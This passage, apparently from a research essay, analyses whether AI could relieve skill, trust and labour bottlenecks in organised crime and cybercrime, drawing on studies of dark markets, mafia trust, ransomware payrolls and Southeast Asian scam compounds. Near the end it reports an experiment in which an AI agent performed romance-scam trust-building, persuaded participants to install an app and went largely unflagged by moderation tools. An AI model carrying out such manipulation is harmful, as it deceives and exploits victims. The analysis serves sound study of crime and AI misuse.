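The researchers also placed 150 people in a network and varied who knew whom. Crime survived higher costs when people had more contacts in other roles. When people mostly knew others in their own role, crime survived only lower costs, and past a certain point it collapsed abruptly. This resembles the structural hole between Anna's group and the programmers, because a town can have many programmers and fraudsters who never meet each other.

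Much of this follows from the model's assumptions that every role is essential, that nobody can learn a new one and that no group can buy a product to fill a gap. The researchers did not fit the model to data from real groups, and they name trust and a chain of command as things to add. The simulation can therefore show what would happen if skills were fixed and all of them were necessary, but not whether real groups lack skills more than they lack trust.

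### What groups could buy on anonymous markets

A group that buys a product doesn't have to search for a partner. *Outsourcing Cybercrime* (van Wegberg, 2020) describes each part of a cybercrime as a "make-or-buy" decision, in which a group can build the part itself or pay a seller and manage with less expertise. Buying is easiest when the product is a commodity, meaning that sellers' versions differ only in price.

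Transaction cost economics is a theory of when buying works. A commodity suits a one-off sale between strangers, because a dissatisfied buyer can go elsewhere. A product made for one buyer is riskier. Either side could cheat the other, because the seller cannot resell the product and the buyer cannot easily replace it. The two sides then tend to trade privately with some form of protection, or the group recruits the specialist as a member.

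van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018), in *Plug and Prey?*, tested how far cybercrime had become a trade in commodities. They used data from eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017, from the original Silk Road to AlphaBay. Most listings on these markets were for drugs. The researchers set those aside and kept 44,060 listings for digital and miscellaneous goods. They labelled 1,500 by hand and trained a program to sort the rest, and they estimated sales from the feedback that buyers left.

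The researchers listed 13 components that an offender might want to buy, based on earlier research on eight criminal business models, including ransomware and card fraud. They found ten of the 13 for sale. The table groups the four smallest of those ten together and adds guides, which the researchers counted as retail goods.

| Component | Listings | Estimated revenue, 2011–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| "Cash-out", largely stolen card data | 12,125 | $7,864,318 |
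| Websites and access to servers | 664 | $286,405 |
| Email lists and spam services | 550 | $97,280 |
| Phone services | 261 | $74,587 |
| Malware | 310 | $57,598 |
| Botnets (networks of infected computers) | 125 | $46,904 |
| Exploits, remote-access tools, apps and hosting | 384 | $47,670 |
| Customer service, web injects, JavaScript malware | none found | none |
| Guides and tutorials | 5,049 | $2,620,635 |

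About 93% of the revenue from components came from the category that van Wegberg and colleagues call "cash-out". The name is misleading because the best sellers were card numbers and full sets of stolen card details, which a buyer still has to turn into money. The category also included some services that exchanged bitcoin for cash, but its revenue is weak evidence of how easily a group could hire a launderer.

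The other nine components together earned about $610,000 in six years. The researchers cite an FBI estimate that ransomware alone made over $1 billion in 2016. They argue that if anyone could assemble a ransomware business from bought parts, profits like that would attract newcomers and sales of the parts would rise sharply. Sales grew only modestly, so they conclude that bottlenecks remain in outsourcing critical parts of these crimes.

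That argument depends on where criminals buy their tools. The researchers acknowledge that anonymous markets suit neither subscriptions nor affiliate programmes, in which a tool's supplier takes a share of the profits. Collier and Clayton describe ransomware services that provide the malware, a control panel and storage for stolen files. The customer only has to deliver the malware, set the ransom, and collect and launder the money. A supplier paid from ransoms would leave little trace in AlphaBay's listings. The low sales are good evidence that few people built criminal businesses from parts bought on these eight markets, but weaker evidence that the parts were unavailable elsewhere.

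Two of the three missing components, web injects and customer service, don't suit a one-off sale between strangers. Web injects are pieces of code that change what a victim sees on a bank's website, so they have to match a particular bank and keep up with its changes. Customer service, such as helping a ransomware victim to pay, continues for as long as the crime does. Transaction cost economics would therefore predict that groups do this work themselves or hire someone they know. Legal companies now use chatbots for customer service, so AI could supply a component that nobody was selling on these markets.

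Guides earned more than four times as much as the nine smaller components combined. The most popular dealt with bitcoin, making money and scamming. Some customers therefore lacked knowledge, or at least thought they did, and a chatbot that answered their questions would compete directly with the guides. But Van Wegberg and colleagues point out that buying a guide differs from outsourcing a component, because the buyer still has to do the work.

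### Written technique and learned skill

The political scientist Michael Kenney, who studied Colombian drug traffickers in *From Pablo to Osama* (2007), distinguishes two kinds of criminal knowledge. He uses the Greek word *techne* for technical knowledge that someone can write down and pass on, such as the instructions in a manual on document forgery. *Metis*, which is close to tacit knowledge, is the practical skill that people develop by doing the work, such as a forger's ability to tell by touch that a passport will fail inspection.

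A group can buy *techne* from a stranger because a document can convey it in full. To get *metis*, or practical skill, the group usually has to hire someone who has it or spend time learning from them. A group that needs *metis* therefore still needs contacts, and it also has to trust the specialist.

Software blurs the distinction, since a programmer can build practical skill into a tool, such as a booter, that other people can use without understanding it. This works when the task is much the same every time, but less well when someone has to respond to an opponent, as when intruders break into a company's network and its defenders are cutting off their access.

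Forums can partly replace a teacher. Members ask questions, read discussions and sometimes pay others to teach them. An AI system can also answer follow-up questions and suggest what went wrong, which a manual cannot do. But beginners often miss details that an expert would consider important, and the system can only respond to what they tell or show it. AI probably conveys more practical skill than a written guide, but less than an experienced colleague working alongside them.

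Criminal groups that lack a skill also find it harder to buy, since someone who knows nothing about malware, for example, cannot easily tell good malware from bad. Forums provide ratings and reviews to help buyers, but the 2020 review by Leukfeldt and colleagues found that these do not always work well and that only a very small proportion of forums have a high level of technical expertise. It also describes an exclusive forum that admitted many applicants without the skills it supposedly required, perhaps because more members meant more customers. Some groups stay with the same specialist for a long time even though forums offer many others. The review does not establish how easily a group could replace a highly skilled specialist.

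### When lack of skill held a group back

In two of the 30 Dutch investigations, a group had members and a plan but could not go ahead without more skill. One was the card-reader group. Before it found its technician, one member bought stolen card data from a criminal group in Britain, but the cards did not work. The group had the money to buy the data and people ready to use it, but earned nothing from the purchase.

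The other case fits less well with the idea that groups can simply buy knowledge. Three people set out to run an online drug market. Two had extensive technical knowledge and the third had long experience of selling drugs. The two technical members built a first version, but it was not good enough to use, so they brought in a programmer whom one of them knew through online forums and a shared interest in bitcoin. The programmer started with one module and soon wrote more, until the founder who had recruited him could no longer make changes to the site himself.

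Two networks in the same study, by comparison, stole from bank accounts using malware, although their core members had only limited technical knowledge. One network bought malware and false identity documents and rented a botnet, all through forums. The other bought only malware, which one of its members then adapted to attack Dutch banks.

The cases seem to differ mainly in how standard the missing part was. The malware networks needed something that many other offenders also wanted, so sellers already offered it. The drug market needed software built for one site, and someone had to keep changing it as the site grew. The network that adapted its malware falls in between, because it bought the general tool and supplied the local knowledge itself.

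How long each group's skill shortage lasted depended on its contacts. The card-reader group had no useful technical contact at first, and its shortage ended when it met one. The drug market's founders already knew a suitable programmer. Lack of skill limited both groups until a contact supplied it, which is probably why studies of successful groups find contacts so important.

AI would probably have helped the drug market more than the card-reader group. The market's founders needed software, knew enough to describe what they wanted, and could test the result by running it. The card-reader group needed someone to alter physical devices, and its members knew too little to check the work.

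### Where technical skill sits in cybercrime

Collier and Clayton divide the people involved in cybercrime into layers by how much technical skill their work takes. The top layer consists of the very few researchers who discover new ways to attack computer systems. Most of them work for universities, security companies or states. Criminals very rarely invent a new type of attack.

Below them are skilled intruders, who break into particular systems. Almost all of them use methods that other people discovered, sometimes combining them in new ways. Their skill is largely tacit and comes from experience, and much of it is organising a project and manipulating people.

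Offenders in the next layer build tools and run infrastructure for others. Collier and Clayton find limited sophistication in this work, since tool builders mostly copy code and phishing kits have barely changed in 15 years. The most useful technical skill is automation. Someone who can automate routine maintenance has a large advantage over rivals who do it by hand, and often rents services to them.

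Entrepreneurs use these tools to make money from victims, and they cause most of the direct, serious harm. Their groups may include one or two technical members, but their success seldom depends on technical skill. They need to find victims, market a scam and manage a business. They also tend to move into crimes that better tools have already made easy. Beginners can just about follow a guide or use a service.

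A case from Lincolnshire, England, shows how much an offender can do with ordinary skills. In April 2020, a 17-year-old schoolboy set up a copy of a gift-voucher website and bought search adverts to attract visitors. In a week he defrauded the company of £6,000. Police later found 12,000 credit card numbers on his computer and 197 PayPal accounts that had received £323,000. The judge called the fraud sophisticated, but Collier and Clayton consider it a run-of-the-mill cybercrime, unusual only because the police solved it.

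Their account draws on their own knowledge of the field and a wide range of earlier studies, but does not measure how many people work in each layer. It dates from 2022, when finding a new flaw still required scarce human experts. OpenAI's Astra can now do some of that work, so the top layer may no longer be so small.

How much that helps an entrepreneur depends on how quickly someone turns a new flaw into a usable tool. Collier and Clayton note that most truly novel attacks either never see wide use or take years to reach criminals. Attacks on a simple flaw in widely used software can spread much faster. In 2021, attackers were breaking into large numbers of systems within hours of researchers disclosing Log4Shell, a weakness in common logging software.

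## Finding accomplices who can be trusted

A criminal group that has found a programmer, or a port worker with the right access, still has to decide whether to trust that person, who could cheat it or inform on it. A legal company can check references, write a contract and sue if the work is bad, but a criminal group can't go to court.

### Why illegal businesses tend to stay small

In *Disorganized Crime* (1983), the economist Peter Reuter found that the markets for bookmaking, loansharking and the "numbers", an illegal lottery, were full of small businesses, many of them marginal and short-lived. Officials had long believed that the Mafia controlled America's illegal gambling and lending through violence and political connections. Reuter tested that belief using police files, confiscated records and interviews with police, prosecutors and informants. He concluded that suppressing competitors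 cost too much for anyone to dominate these markets.

Illegality also makes it expensive for a criminal organisation to grow. Police often let a junior offender off lightly in return for evidence against a senior one, so every new employee is another person with a reason to talk to them. A boss can divide the work so that few people know much, pay extra for loyalty, or frighten the staff. Dividing the work makes it harder to manage. Frightening the staff raises wages, because employees want more pay if the boss might punish the wrong person.

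Outsiders are just as hard to deal with. A bookmaker cannot show a lender audited accounts, because they would be evidence of a crime. A brand name that customers recognise also helps the police. An illegal business therefore has to grow mostly out of its own profits, and it often ends when its founder goes to prison. These problems increase with the number of people involved, so they limit a large organisation much more than they limit two old friends working together.

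### Telling a criminal from a detective

An offender who meets a stranger may not know whether the stranger is a criminal. The sociologist Diego Gambetta's *Codes of the Underworld* (2009) opens with a woman who wanted to hire a killer. According to Blattman's retelling in *The difficulties of criminal coordination*, she called a firm named Guns for Hire without noticing that it staged Wild West shows. She later gave $2,000 to an undercover detective and was sentenced to four and a half years.

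Gambetta approaches this problem through costly signals, which are convincing because copying them would demand too much of an impostor. *Criminal ISO other criminals*, which carries an extract from his book, notes that criminal slang or dark glasses prove very little, because a police officer can use them too. A facial tattoo is more persuasive. *Reading People's Faces*, Reason's review of the book, explains that it commits the wearer to a life among people who treat prison experience as a recommendation. Blattman names prison itself as the best way to screen accomplices, presumably because few undercover officers would serve a long sentence to support a cover story.

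Such signals have drawbacks for genuine criminals too. A prison term takes years, and witnesses easily remember a tattooed face. The signals also show only that someone is a criminal, and a real thief may still steal from partners. Criminals also don't always spot an impostor. The FBI agent Joseph Pistone spent six years inside New York's Bonanno crime family under the name Donnie Brasco, as the sociologist Paolo Campana recounts in the RCMP's *A matter of mistrust*.

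### Relatives, shared secrets and violence

Working with relatives avoids much of this uncertainty. Criminals know who their cousins are and where to find them, and can retaliate against the family of a cousin who cheats or talks. Campana therefore describes relatives as hostages. During the Sicilian Mafia war of 1982–84, killers murdered eight relatives of the mafioso Tommaso Buscetta, including two sons and a brother, although they had no role in the Mafia. More of his relatives were killed after he became a state witness.

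Some groups have exchanged hostages. *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2019) quotes testimony from 1992 about the cocaine trade between Colombia and Calabria. According to the witness, the Colombians sent family members to Europe, whose lives guaranteed the Colombians' promises, and the Calabrian Mafia sent hostages to Colombia.

Members have only so many relatives, though, and a group that needs a chemist may not have one in the family. Witness protection also weakens threats against an informer's relatives by moving them somewhere secret.

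Unrelated partners can hold each other's secrets instead. If two people have committed a violent crime together, either can send the other to prison. Campana and Federico Varese tested whether this creates trust, using police wiretaps of two mafia groups. The wiretaps recorded about 1,400 contacts among 51 members of a Camorra group from near Naples, and 295 contacts among 22 members of a Russian group that had moved to Rome. Members who shared information about violent acts were in contact more often, even about tasks such as obtaining clean bank accounts. Blood ties had a similar but weaker effect, even in the family-based Camorra group. The link could partly run the other way, since a boss would presumably give violent jobs to people already trusted.

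An experiment can separate cause from effect more clearly. Gambetta and Przepiorka had 186 students in Bologna play a game about sharing loot. Each of two players chose whether to join a venture, and if either stayed out, both received €4.50. If both joined, a coin toss decided who held the takings. That player could share, giving each €6.50, or take €8.50 and leave the other with a loss of €1. If both players plan to take the €8.50, each can expect an average of 0.5 × €8.50 − 0.5 × €1 = €3.75 from joining, which is less than the €4.50 from staying out.

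After eight rounds, the researchers labelled as "hawks" the 94 students who had chosen to run off at least three times, and the other 92 as "doves". In some later rounds, a player who knew that a partner was a hawk could pay €0.50 to fine that partner €4, so the label worked like evidence of an old crime. Hawks mostly cheated each other without the fine, but when it was available, pairs of hawks who had both chosen to reveal their labels cooperated about as often as pairs of doves. However, most hawks kept their labels hidden, and they revealed them less often when the fine was available.

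Real offenders have the same difficulty, because nobody wants to be the first to confess. They also can't be sure that a partner has destroyed every copy of the evidence. An arrest can break the arrangement, since police may offer one partner leniency for incriminating the others.

Groups can also enforce agreements with violence, but violence attracts police and makes associates nervous. In the 1960s, a microphone hidden in the office of Angelo de Carlo, a New Jersey mafioso, recorded his suspicions that the manager of one of his illegal lotteries was cheating him. De Carlo tried repeatedly to find out whether this was true, but never punished the man. Violence is rarely an option online, because partners may not know each other's names or live in the same country.

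### How cybercriminals learned to trade with strangers

Large-scale cooperation therefore seems unlikely in online crime. In *The Cybercrime Industry* (2025), Lusthaus examines how online crime became an industry anyway. He interviewed almost 250 police officers, security professionals and former cybercriminals in 20 countries over seven years, and used court documents and the archives of criminal forums.

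He answers that forums extended ordinary ways of judging a partner to thousands of people. Offenders prefer partners who have already delivered. A former malware dealer explained that such a partner earns more by continuing to trade than by stealing once. When offenders need somebody new, they ask people they trust for a recommendation. Both methods work only within a circle of acquaintances, whereas a forum can show every member a seller's ratings, reviews and past disputes.

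More exclusive forums also commonly require two existing members to vouch for a newcomer, and may expel those sponsors or make them compensate victims if the newcomer cheats. This gives sponsors a reason to be careful, which makes their recommendations more credible.

For large deals, traders can use escrow. A guarantor, often a forum administrator, holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive and typically keeps 3–5% as a fee. If the two sides disagree, an arbitrator may examine their chat logs and ban whoever broke the agreement.

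Criminals who use a guarantor still have to trust that person not to take the money. Interviewees said such theft was very rare in the markets Lusthaus studied, because guarantors had spent years building reputations that one theft would destroy. Online drug markets have a worse record. The administrators of one disappeared with $12 million.

The fee is evidence of how scarce trust is. At 3–5%, it suggests that established traders can protect a simple purchase fairly cheaply. But escrow protects only against cheating. A guarantor cannot ensure that a customer is not a police officer, or that a partner will stay silent after an arrest.

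Lusthaus and the criminologist Benoît Dupont examined these arrangements on Darkode, a vetted English-language forum that ran from 2008 to 2015. New members needed a sponsor or an interview, and four administrators made 38% of the invitations. The archive still contained 160 disputes that the two researchers could classify. In 35 of them, a seller had taken the money and delivered nothing. The median loss was $300 and the largest was $18,000. Administrators banned the accused in 12.5% of cases and ordered compensation in 9.4%, while over three-quarters of cases had no standard outcome.

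These figures do not give a rate of cheating, because nobody knows how many deals went well or how many victims kept quiet. Lusthaus argues that the system needed only to reduce risk, and points out that fraud also occurs on eBay and that many legal disputes never reach a clear result.

His main evidence is historical. In the 1990s, cybercriminals mostly worked alone or with a few others. Around 2000, forums began to replace chat channels, and trade grew quickly. Keith Mularski, an FBI agent, later infiltrated DarkMarket, a leading forum, and became one of its administrators. After the arrests that followed, many experienced offenders retreated to small, closed groups or worked with people they knew in person.

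The growth after 2000 may have had other causes, such as the spread of online banking and shopping. The retreat after the DarkMarket case is stronger evidence that trust limits the size of criminal networks, because the opportunities for fraud remained while large forums began to seem less safe.

### Why cheating can ruin a market

*Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), by the Microsoft researchers Herley and Florêncio, gives a much bleaker account of online markets. In the chat channels where criminals advertised stolen data, card numbers sold for between $0.50 and $12, even when the account behind them held thousands. Herley and Florêncio began by asking why anyone would sell something so valuable for so little.

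Their explanation uses the economist George Akerlof's theory of a "market for lemons", named after bad used cars. Suppose sellers value their goods at anywhere from $0 to $100, spread evenly, and buyers value each item 50% more than its seller does. Every item could be sold if buyers could see its quality, but only the seller can. At a price of $60, sellers offer only goods they value at $60 or less. Those goods are worth $30 on average to sellers and $45 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $60. No trade takes place at any price, because the goods on offer are always worth, on average, at most three-quarters of the price to buyers.

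Herley and Florêncio argue that stolen card numbers fit this theory even better than used cars do:

1. The seller knows whether the card is real and whether other people have already bought it, but the buyer doesn't.
2. An honest seller cannot prove it. A picture of an account balance is no help, because anyone can alter a picture.
3. Buyers allow for the risk by offering less, so honest sellers earn less than their goods are worth and tend to leave.
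4. Cheats, known as rippers, have no goods to pay for and stay. The average quality falls further, and buyers offer still less.

The researchers call the resulting loss a "ripper tax" and illustrate how large it could be. Suppose a card number costs $3.50, and a working card yields $35 on average after banks have blocked most of the fraud. A buyer who wants to double their money needs an average return of $7 per number, which they get if one number in five works. The price is therefore consistent with rippers making 80% of the sales and taking 80% of what buyers spend. The example does not measure how much cheating actually occurs.

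However, 22% of the card numbers that people posted on one channel failed a simple arithmetic check that every real card number passes, which is direct evidence of poor quality.

People who have found an honest partner can avoid the tax by dealing with that partner again. Herley and Florêncio therefore expect two tiers. Organised gangs work with partners they know and take most of the profit, while newcomers trade on open channels with each other and with cheats. On this view, a market's activity is a poor guide to how much money criminals make.

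The main objection is that the theory applies only where buyers lack reliable information about sellers. Herley and Florêncio studied chat channels, where a seller with a bad reputation could choose a new name. A former cybercriminal whom Lusthaus interviewed also blamed the fact that those channels kept no lasting record. Forums do keep one, so a seller with years of good reviews would lose a lot by starting again. Buyers can also use escrow, and one who would otherwise lose 80% of purchases to rippers would gladly pay a reliable guarantor 5%.

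The low prices may also reflect a shortage of people who can turn card numbers into money, since those few can demand a large discount even from honest sellers. Herley and Florêncio allow for bank controls and the buyer's profit, but they had no confirmed sales from which to separate these effects. Van Wegberg and colleagues later found substantial sales of stolen card data on anonymous markets, so such trade can work to some extent. The lemons argument probably describes open markets without reputations well, and explains why offenders put so much effort into building forums that have them.

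### What AI could change

An AI system cannot vouch for a stranger as a forum sponsor can, because it loses nothing if the stranger turns out to be a thief. It could help check newcomers, for example by comparing their posts across several forums. That would help most on large forums, where checking everyone by hand takes a lot of work.

Cheats can use AI as well. Online reputations consist largely of text, such as reviews, old posts and chat logs, which language models can produce convincingly and very cheaply. Herley and Florêncio give an example of how fake goods could stop trade. Suppose it costs a seller $1 to obtain a card number, and buyers earn $1.50 from it on average. If somebody offers an equal number of worthless ones, the average falls to $0.75, which is less than the seller's cost, so trade stops. Other researchers had suggested this as a tactic against the markets, and Herley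 and Florêncio observe that rippers were already doing much the same.

Some signals are harder to fake, such as money held by a guarantor, an introduction from someone who would be held responsible for a mistake, or a meeting in person. Lusthaus quotes Gambetta's remark that showing one's face is like giving a hostage, because it reveals one's identity. AI-generated video weakens that guarantee on video calls but not in person. Easily made fakes might therefore push offenders back towards old friends and face-to-face meetings, as the DarkMarket case did. This would be easier for established groups than for newcomers who know nobody.

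AI could help a criminal group by reducing the number of people it has to trust. In Lusthaus's *How Does the Business of Cybercrime Work?*, a typical malware project has a manager, a couple of programmers and a salesman, and the buyer may then need a whole team to use the product. Software that did some of those jobs would leave fewer people who could cheat the group or inform on it.

A simple formula shows how much this might matter. If each of n partners betrays the group with probability q, and each decides independently, the chance that nobody does is

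(1 − q)ⁿ

If each partner has a 5% chance of betraying the others (q = 5%), the chance that nobody does is about 60% with ten partners (0.95¹⁰) and about 86% with three (0.95³). If one betrayal ruins the crime, replacing seven of the ten partners with an AI system raises the chance of success by 43% in relative terms, even if the system does their jobs no better than they did. The size of the gain depends heavily on how trustworthy the partners are.

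| Chance that each partner betrays | Nobody betrays, with ten partners | Nobody betrays, with three partners |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 97% |
| 5% | 60% | 86% |
| 20% | 11% | 51% |

A tight family group in the first row gains little, while a group of strangers in the last row becomes almost five times as likely to avoid betrayal. AI might therefore loosen this constraint most for people who have no trusted contacts.

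The partners' risks of talking are probably not independent, because one arrest can put pressure on everybody. Suppose there is a 90% chance that police leave the group alone and nobody talks, and a 10% chance that they investigate and each partner talks with probability 50%. The average risk per person is still 5%, but the chance that nobody talks is about 90% with ten partners and 91% with three, so removing seven people barely helps.

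The formula also keeps q the same as the group shrinks. In a smaller group, each person may know more and handle more money, which would make betrayal more tempting and more damaging. Three partners with a q of about 16% would be no safer than ten with a q of 5%. But q could also fall, because a group that needs only three people can choose the three it trusts most. With three close relatives at 2% each, the chance that nobody betrays would be 94%.

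A single betrayal does not always ruin a crime. If a boss has divided the work well, a courier may know only one other person, so replacing that courier with software would protect the group less than the formula suggests. The calculation also assumes that using an AI system carries no risk of betrayal, although the company that provides it may monitor for misuse and report what it finds.

Finally, the seven people who leave must be doing work that AI can take over. AI might replace a programmer or translator, but it cannot replace a corrupt port worker or a money mule. The people who remain may be the ones most able to steal or most exposed to arrest. If the seven replaceable partners each had a 1% chance of betraying the group and the other three each had a 14% chance, removing the seven would raise the chance of no betrayal only from 59% to 64%.

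## Staff and routine work

Much of the work in organised crime is dull, such as answering customers, keeping servers running or sending the same opening message to hundreds of strangers. A group that cannot find enough people for these jobs cannot grow, however skilled or loyal its core members are.

### Boredom among booter operators

*Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, examines what running an online criminal service involves. The researchers held 11 interview sessions with people who ran denial-of-service booters, some with small groups or with people they had already interviewed. They then looked for similar accounts in chat channels and in an archive of more than 70 million forum posts.

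The operators spent most of their time keeping servers online, dealing with complaints and coping with hosting and payment companies that shut them out. Customers noticed this work only when it failed, and then often moved to a competitor. The work also earned operators little respect among hackers, who admire technical skill.

Some operators liked the easy routine, and one said he could make money while sitting in a chair and smoking cannabis. Another lost all motivation after almost a year of repeating the same checks every few hours, and quit. Criminologists usually treat boredom as a reason people start committing crime, but Collier and colleagues conclude that it can also be a reason they stop. They suggest that police takedowns may work better than they seem to, because each one adds tedious repair work.

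Software could do much of this upkeep, but most operators lacked the skill to automate it. Their lack of knowledge therefore added to the shortage of labour, and an AI system that wrote the programs could ease both. Tired operators might then stay in business longer. The number of attacks might not rise much, though, because the British advertising campaign suggested that the trade depends more on how many customers are willing to buy.

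The study covers English-language services run by members of a hacker subculture, who can leave when they get bored. People who work for a wage or under threat are less free to leave.

### Conti's payroll

Conti was one of the largest ransomware groups, which lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them. In February 2022, a Ukrainian security researcher leaked Conti's internal chats. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) analysed 168,624 of the messages, from 463 user names, and traced payments to the Bitcoin addresses in them.

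Salaries accounted for $21.9 million, or about 70%, of the $31.2 million in identifiable expenses. One manager, known as Mango, listed five teams with 81 people and a monthly payroll of $146,294, or about $1,800 per person. These teams were only part of the organisation.

The security news site Krebs on Security (2022) also went through the chats. Mango counted 62 employees on 18 July 2021 and 87 salaried employees on 30 July. Most staff earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month, and people who saw the job adverts complained that Conti was recruiting "galley slaves". One job was to check about every four hours, as updates came out, whether Windows' built-in antivirus program could detect the group's malware. Low-level staff often burned out and left, so Conti had to keep recruiting.

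Conti clearly needed a lot of labour, but it paid little for it. The largest likely ransom that Gray and colleagues discovered was $9.5 million. Conti's core group most often kept 20% of a ransom and passed the rest to the affiliate who carried out the attack. At that rate, its share of that one ransom would have covered the wages of Mango's 81 people for 13 months. A group that could add 25 people in 12 days at such wages was probably not short of ordinary staff, although it may have been short of good programmers. Replacing all of Mango's staff with AI would have saved less than $1.8 million a year.

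Poor organisation may have cost Conti more than wages did. According to Krebs on Security, the group repeatedly lost control of infected computers, each a possible source of ransom, through simple mistakes, in one case because nobody had paid to renew a domain name. An AI agent that did routine work such as paying bills on time might have helped Conti more than one that wrote malware.

### Forced labour in scam compounds

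In Southeast Asia, fraud groups get much of their labour by force. They recruit people with advertisements for well-paid jobs abroad, then hold them in guarded compounds and make them defraud strangers online.

The latest figures come from the International Organization for Migration (IOM), the UN's migration agency, which warned in July 2026 that trafficking into these compounds was rising sharply. It estimates that they hold up to 300,000 workers in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos (The Straits Times, *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging*, 2026). The workers come from more than 80 countries (Farge, *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centers is surging*, 2026).

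The figure of 300,000 does not seem to be a new count. *A Wicked Problem*, a report that the UN human rights office (OHCHR) published in February 2026, gives it as "at least" 300,000 and cites three earlier sources. Two of them give only "hundreds of thousands", so the number probably comes from the third, a May 2024 report by the United States Institute of Peace.

The count of countries has a different basis. The February report gave 66, which covers cases between January 2023 and March 2025, according to a map reproduced by UN News (2026). The later figure of 80 may reflect better reporting as well as wider recruitment.

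Earlier estimates were just as uncertain. In 2023, the UN human rights office cited estimates of at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia. UNOG Newsroom's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia* explains that secrecy and gaps in the official response made the numbers hard to establish. The Diplomat's *UN Report Details Massive Scale of Southeast Asia’s ‘Scamdemic’* (2023) notes that the UN's drugs and crime office qualified such estimates with the words "if accurate". Comparing the 2023 and 2026 figures therefore cannot show how fast the workforce has grown.

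The same office estimates that scams caused losses of $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The IOM quoted only the top of that range, which DW describes as covering East Asia, Australia and New Zealand.

The compounds are good evidence that these groups need large numbers of people. Holding thousands of captives takes walls, guards and recruiters, and it attracts attention from foreign governments. Groups would be unlikely to do this if a few volunteers could run the scams. Compound operators also buy and sell workers, sometimes through online marketplaces. Of 58 survivors whom Amnesty International interviewed, 32 said that they had been sold, that they had seen others sold, or that managers had threatened to sell them.

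It is less clear that labour limits how much the groups earn. They may force people to work because it is cheaper than paying wages, not because nobody would take the job. OHCHR heard of people who knew about the scams and went to the compounds anyway because they needed money, although volunteers reportedly suffered the same abuse as everyone else. About 7,000 people got out of compounds on the Thai–Myanmar border in just over two weeks in February 2025, but observers say operators generally replace released workers soon after a raid.

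The shortage may be greater for particular skills. The head of the IOM said that recruits often speak very good English and have degrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns of Growing Trafficking Pipeline to Online Scam Centers* (2026).

### How much of the talking AI could do

In a romance-baiting scam, a scammer builds a friendship or romance with a victim over weeks or months before steering them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

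The scam has three stages. Workers first contact strangers and drop those who seem poor or suspicious. They then build trust by chatting every day, and finally pass the victim to a senior colleague who takes the money. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages, following scripts and playbooks. The other 13% handled the final stage, management, money laundering and technology.

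In the paper's abstract, the researchers call this 87% of labour "readily susceptible to automation". The number is a share of staff in one division. The researchers judged that AI could do those jobs because they are scripted and text-based, but did not measure how much of the work an AI system could complete.

From late 2024, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI. All reported daily use of ChatGPT in their operations, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. None described a system that built trust with victims entirely on its own. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model.

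These tools were already routine when the IOM warned of rising trafficking in 2026, so they had apparently not reduced the demand for workers by then. They may have increased it, since a worker who can use them to write in Spanish, French and Arabic can reach more victims.

To test whether AI could do the trust-building, Gressel and colleagues asked volunteers to text two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed that both partners were human, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Developers have since replaced those models with much stronger ones. The human partners worked at a university and had six hours of training in scammers' methods. Of 36 volunteers, four took part in a pilot and ten withdrew, which left 22.

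Participants trusted the AI partner more (p = 0.007; chance alone would produce a gap this large about seven times in 1,000). The difference was clearest for emotional trust. It was not statistically significant on two of the four separate scales, those for reliability and trust online.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The paper reports that 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human, which must mean ten and four of the 22 participants. Ten out of 22 is 45.45%, so the first figure should be rounded to 45%.

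A difference of six people is weak evidence. Each participant dealt with both partners, so the strength of the result depends on how many installed both apps, which the paper does not report. An exact test for paired data gives p = 0.03 if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, and p = 0.18 if none did. The partners also recommended different apps. The human's was a puzzle game and the AI's was a productivity tool, which some participants may simply have preferred.

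The researchers also write that participants sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI, "nearly 2x more" than to the human, but those percentages would mean between 2.3 and 4 times as many.

Real scammers have months of practice, and the researchers acknowledge that such scammers would probably do better than the study's human partners. Participants had also agreed to chat every day, whereas a real target can stop replying. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than investing savings. After learning that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, but some participants had already had doubts during the week.

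The study is therefore fairly good evidence that AI can keep up a friendly conversation for a week at least as well as briefly trained staff. It provides little evidence about whether AI can get people to hand over money.

Existing safeguards would probably not have stopped such an agent. The researchers ran three companies' moderation tools on 250 AI-generated romance-baiting conversations. One tool flagged 18.8% of them, but only because it misclassified innocent remarks, for example as harassment. The early stages of the scam look like ordinary friendship, so a filter that checks single messages has little to detect.

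Even full automation of the first two stages might not raise a group's income much. In the division of 300, about 39 people did everything else. If they were already working at full capacity, the division could not take money from any more victims, and AI would only save it the cost of the other 261 people. If all 300 could do the remaining jobs, the division could handle about 7.7 times as many victims (1 ÷ 0.13). The lower end of this range seems more likely at first, because insiders said that groups trust only their most skilled people with the final stage.

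### Tasks that need a body

Other jobs need someone who is in a particular place or has a legal identity, so software cannot do them itself. Examples are carrying drugs or cash, acting as a money mule, and threatening or injuring people for pay.

Groups often recruit strangers online for a single task of this kind. Europol calls one version "violence-as-a-service" and set up a taskforce against it in April 2025. One person orders an attack, a recruiter advertises it on social media or a messaging app, and someone else, often a teenager, carries it out. Minors may be easier to impress or pressure than adults, and they may expect lighter punishment. A recruit who has never met whoever ordered the attack also has little to tell the police.

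Such recruits are easy to replace but unreliable. A teenager with no experience may fail, get caught or disappear with the money. The recruiter also has to find candidates, explain the task, check that they did it and pay them. An AI agent could probably do much of this work, because the work is mostly sending messages.

Civil society groups in Vietnam told OHCHR that most people convicted of trafficking for scam operations were first-time offenders who had worked as recruiters or transporters. AI might take over some of the recruiting, but people would still have to transport the victims.

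### AI agents that hire people

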